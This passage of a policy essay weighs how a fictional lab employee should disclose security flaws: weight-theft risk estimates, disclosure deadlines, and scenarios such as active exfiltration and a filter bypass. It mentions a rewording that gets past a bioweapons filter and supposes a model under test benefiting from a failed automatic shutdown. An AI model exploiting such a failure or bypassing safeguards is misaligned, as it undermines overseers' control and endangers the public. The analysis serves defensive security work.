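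Suppose Ines publishes the details on day 90, managers fix the quick problems within a couple of days, and thieves have a 2% chance of getting in first. After that, the monthly risk depends on how much of the report is still useful to thieves. If it describes the parts of the system that Tarn is slowly rebuilding, the risk might stay at 0.5%. If the quick repairs make the report obsolete, the risk falls to 0.1%.

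| What happens | Chance of theft within 18 months |
|---|---|
| Nobody reports the weakness | 16.5% |
| The confidential route works by 1 July | 3.6% |
| The confidential route fails after the first cut in access | 8.9% |
| Details appear on day 90 and stay useful to thieves | 10.7% |
| Details appear on day 90 and soon become obsolete | 5.1% |

If the authorities can't get Tarn to act, but Tarn could quickly fix everything the report describes, publishing the details leaves the weights safer than a failed confidential warning. Even when a quick fix is possible, the confidential route is better on average if it has more than about a 70% chance of working. If the details would stay useful to thieves, a confidential warning is better even if it fails.

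The table leaves out some harms of publication. Ines would probably lose her legal protection and her job, and Tarn would lose an engineer who knew where the problems were. But an employee who has watched the authorities ignore several earlier warnings may reasonably put the chance of success well below 70%. That is a good reason not to wait as long before publishing the notice without details.

### Changing one fact at a time

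*Theft is under way.* On 3 March, Ines sees that someone is copying very large files to an unknown address. She should phone the lab's incident team instead of writing a report. A thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy about 1.1 terabytes, possibly a large part of a frontier model, in two and a half hours, which is how long OpenAI's September run continued after its automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI's rule from August 2026 is a better guide than any disclosure deadline. Under that rule, when monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI wrote the rule for the behaviour of models, but it would work equally well for theft by people.

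CVD allows seven days for flaws under attack, which is far too long to wait to stop the copying. That deadline may suit the next stage, telling governments and other labs that a stolen model could be in use. Tarn should tell the authorities the same day and keep the logs as evidence. A public notice could follow quickly, since other people may need to defend themselves against the model. The thief's route should stay secret until Tarn has closed it, because a second thief could use it.

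*Tarn denies the problem.* The head of security replies on 8 March that the lab complies fully with its framework. Ines now has no reason to wait until 2 April, because Tarn is not working on a repair. She can suggest a quick test. Tarn could put a worthless file under the same protection as the weights and ask an authorised tester to copy it without a second person's approval. If the copy succeeds, the approval check is off. RAND recommends that outside specialists test for insider threats at SL3 and try to extract the weights at SL4, so this is an ordinary request for a lab that takes theft seriously.

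If Tarn refuses the test, Ines can report that refusal along with her evidence. She should not run the test herself, even though an outside researcher would normally demonstrate a flaw to an unwilling vendor. Tarn could call her demonstration an attempted theft and shift the argument from its security to her conduct. If the framework promises only "restricted access" and gives no number, Tarn could also argue that limiting access to 600 people keeps that promise, and Ines would need an expert to explain why the restriction is too weak.

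*Ines is mistaken.* The 600 people can open the folder, but a separate control that she has never seen stops them from copying anything. This is an easy mistake to make, because RAND expects a lab to have two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and few employees would know them all. Under the confidential timetable, an engineer shows Ines the second control and she closes the report within a week or two. Tarn has lost a few hours of work, and perhaps some convenience if it cut access in the meantime. The law still protects Ines if she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported.

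Automatic publication would have shown Tarn's customers a false accusation and taught thieves how to get past the outer layer. The chance that a warning is mistaken is also a reason for Tarn to show Ines its evidence rather than just assure her that all is well, since a lab hiding a weakness would offer the same assurance. If the second control is too secret for her to see, the institute could check it and tell her only the result.

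*The weakness is a failing safeguard.* Ines learns that a simple change of wording gets past the filter that stops Tarn's public model from helping with biological weapons. Cutting staff access to the weights would not help, because any customer could try the wording. As an interim measure, Tarn would have to tighten the filter, even if it then refused some harmless questions, or withdraw the model from some users. The deadlines should also be shorter, because thousands of people could discover the flaw. Ines could ask for an interim measure within a day or two and go to the institute after a week.

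She should also want other labs to be told in confidence, because their filters may have the same gap. CVD fits this case better than it fits weight security, because many people could find the flaw and several vendors may need to fix it. After fixing it, the labs could publish a general account to help others build better filters. The exact wording should probably stay secret for longer, because it may still work on older models whose weights anyone can download.

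A safeguard that only the lab can test is a different case. Suppose Ines had known in advance that an automatic shutdown like OpenAI's would fail. Outsiders could not have exploited the flaw, but a model under test might have benefited from it within hours. The obvious interim measures would be to put a person beside the controls or to stop running the model until someone had shown that the shutdown worked, and neither needs 14 days. If Tarn refused both, Ines would have good reason to go to the institute before the next run started, whatever date her timetable gave.
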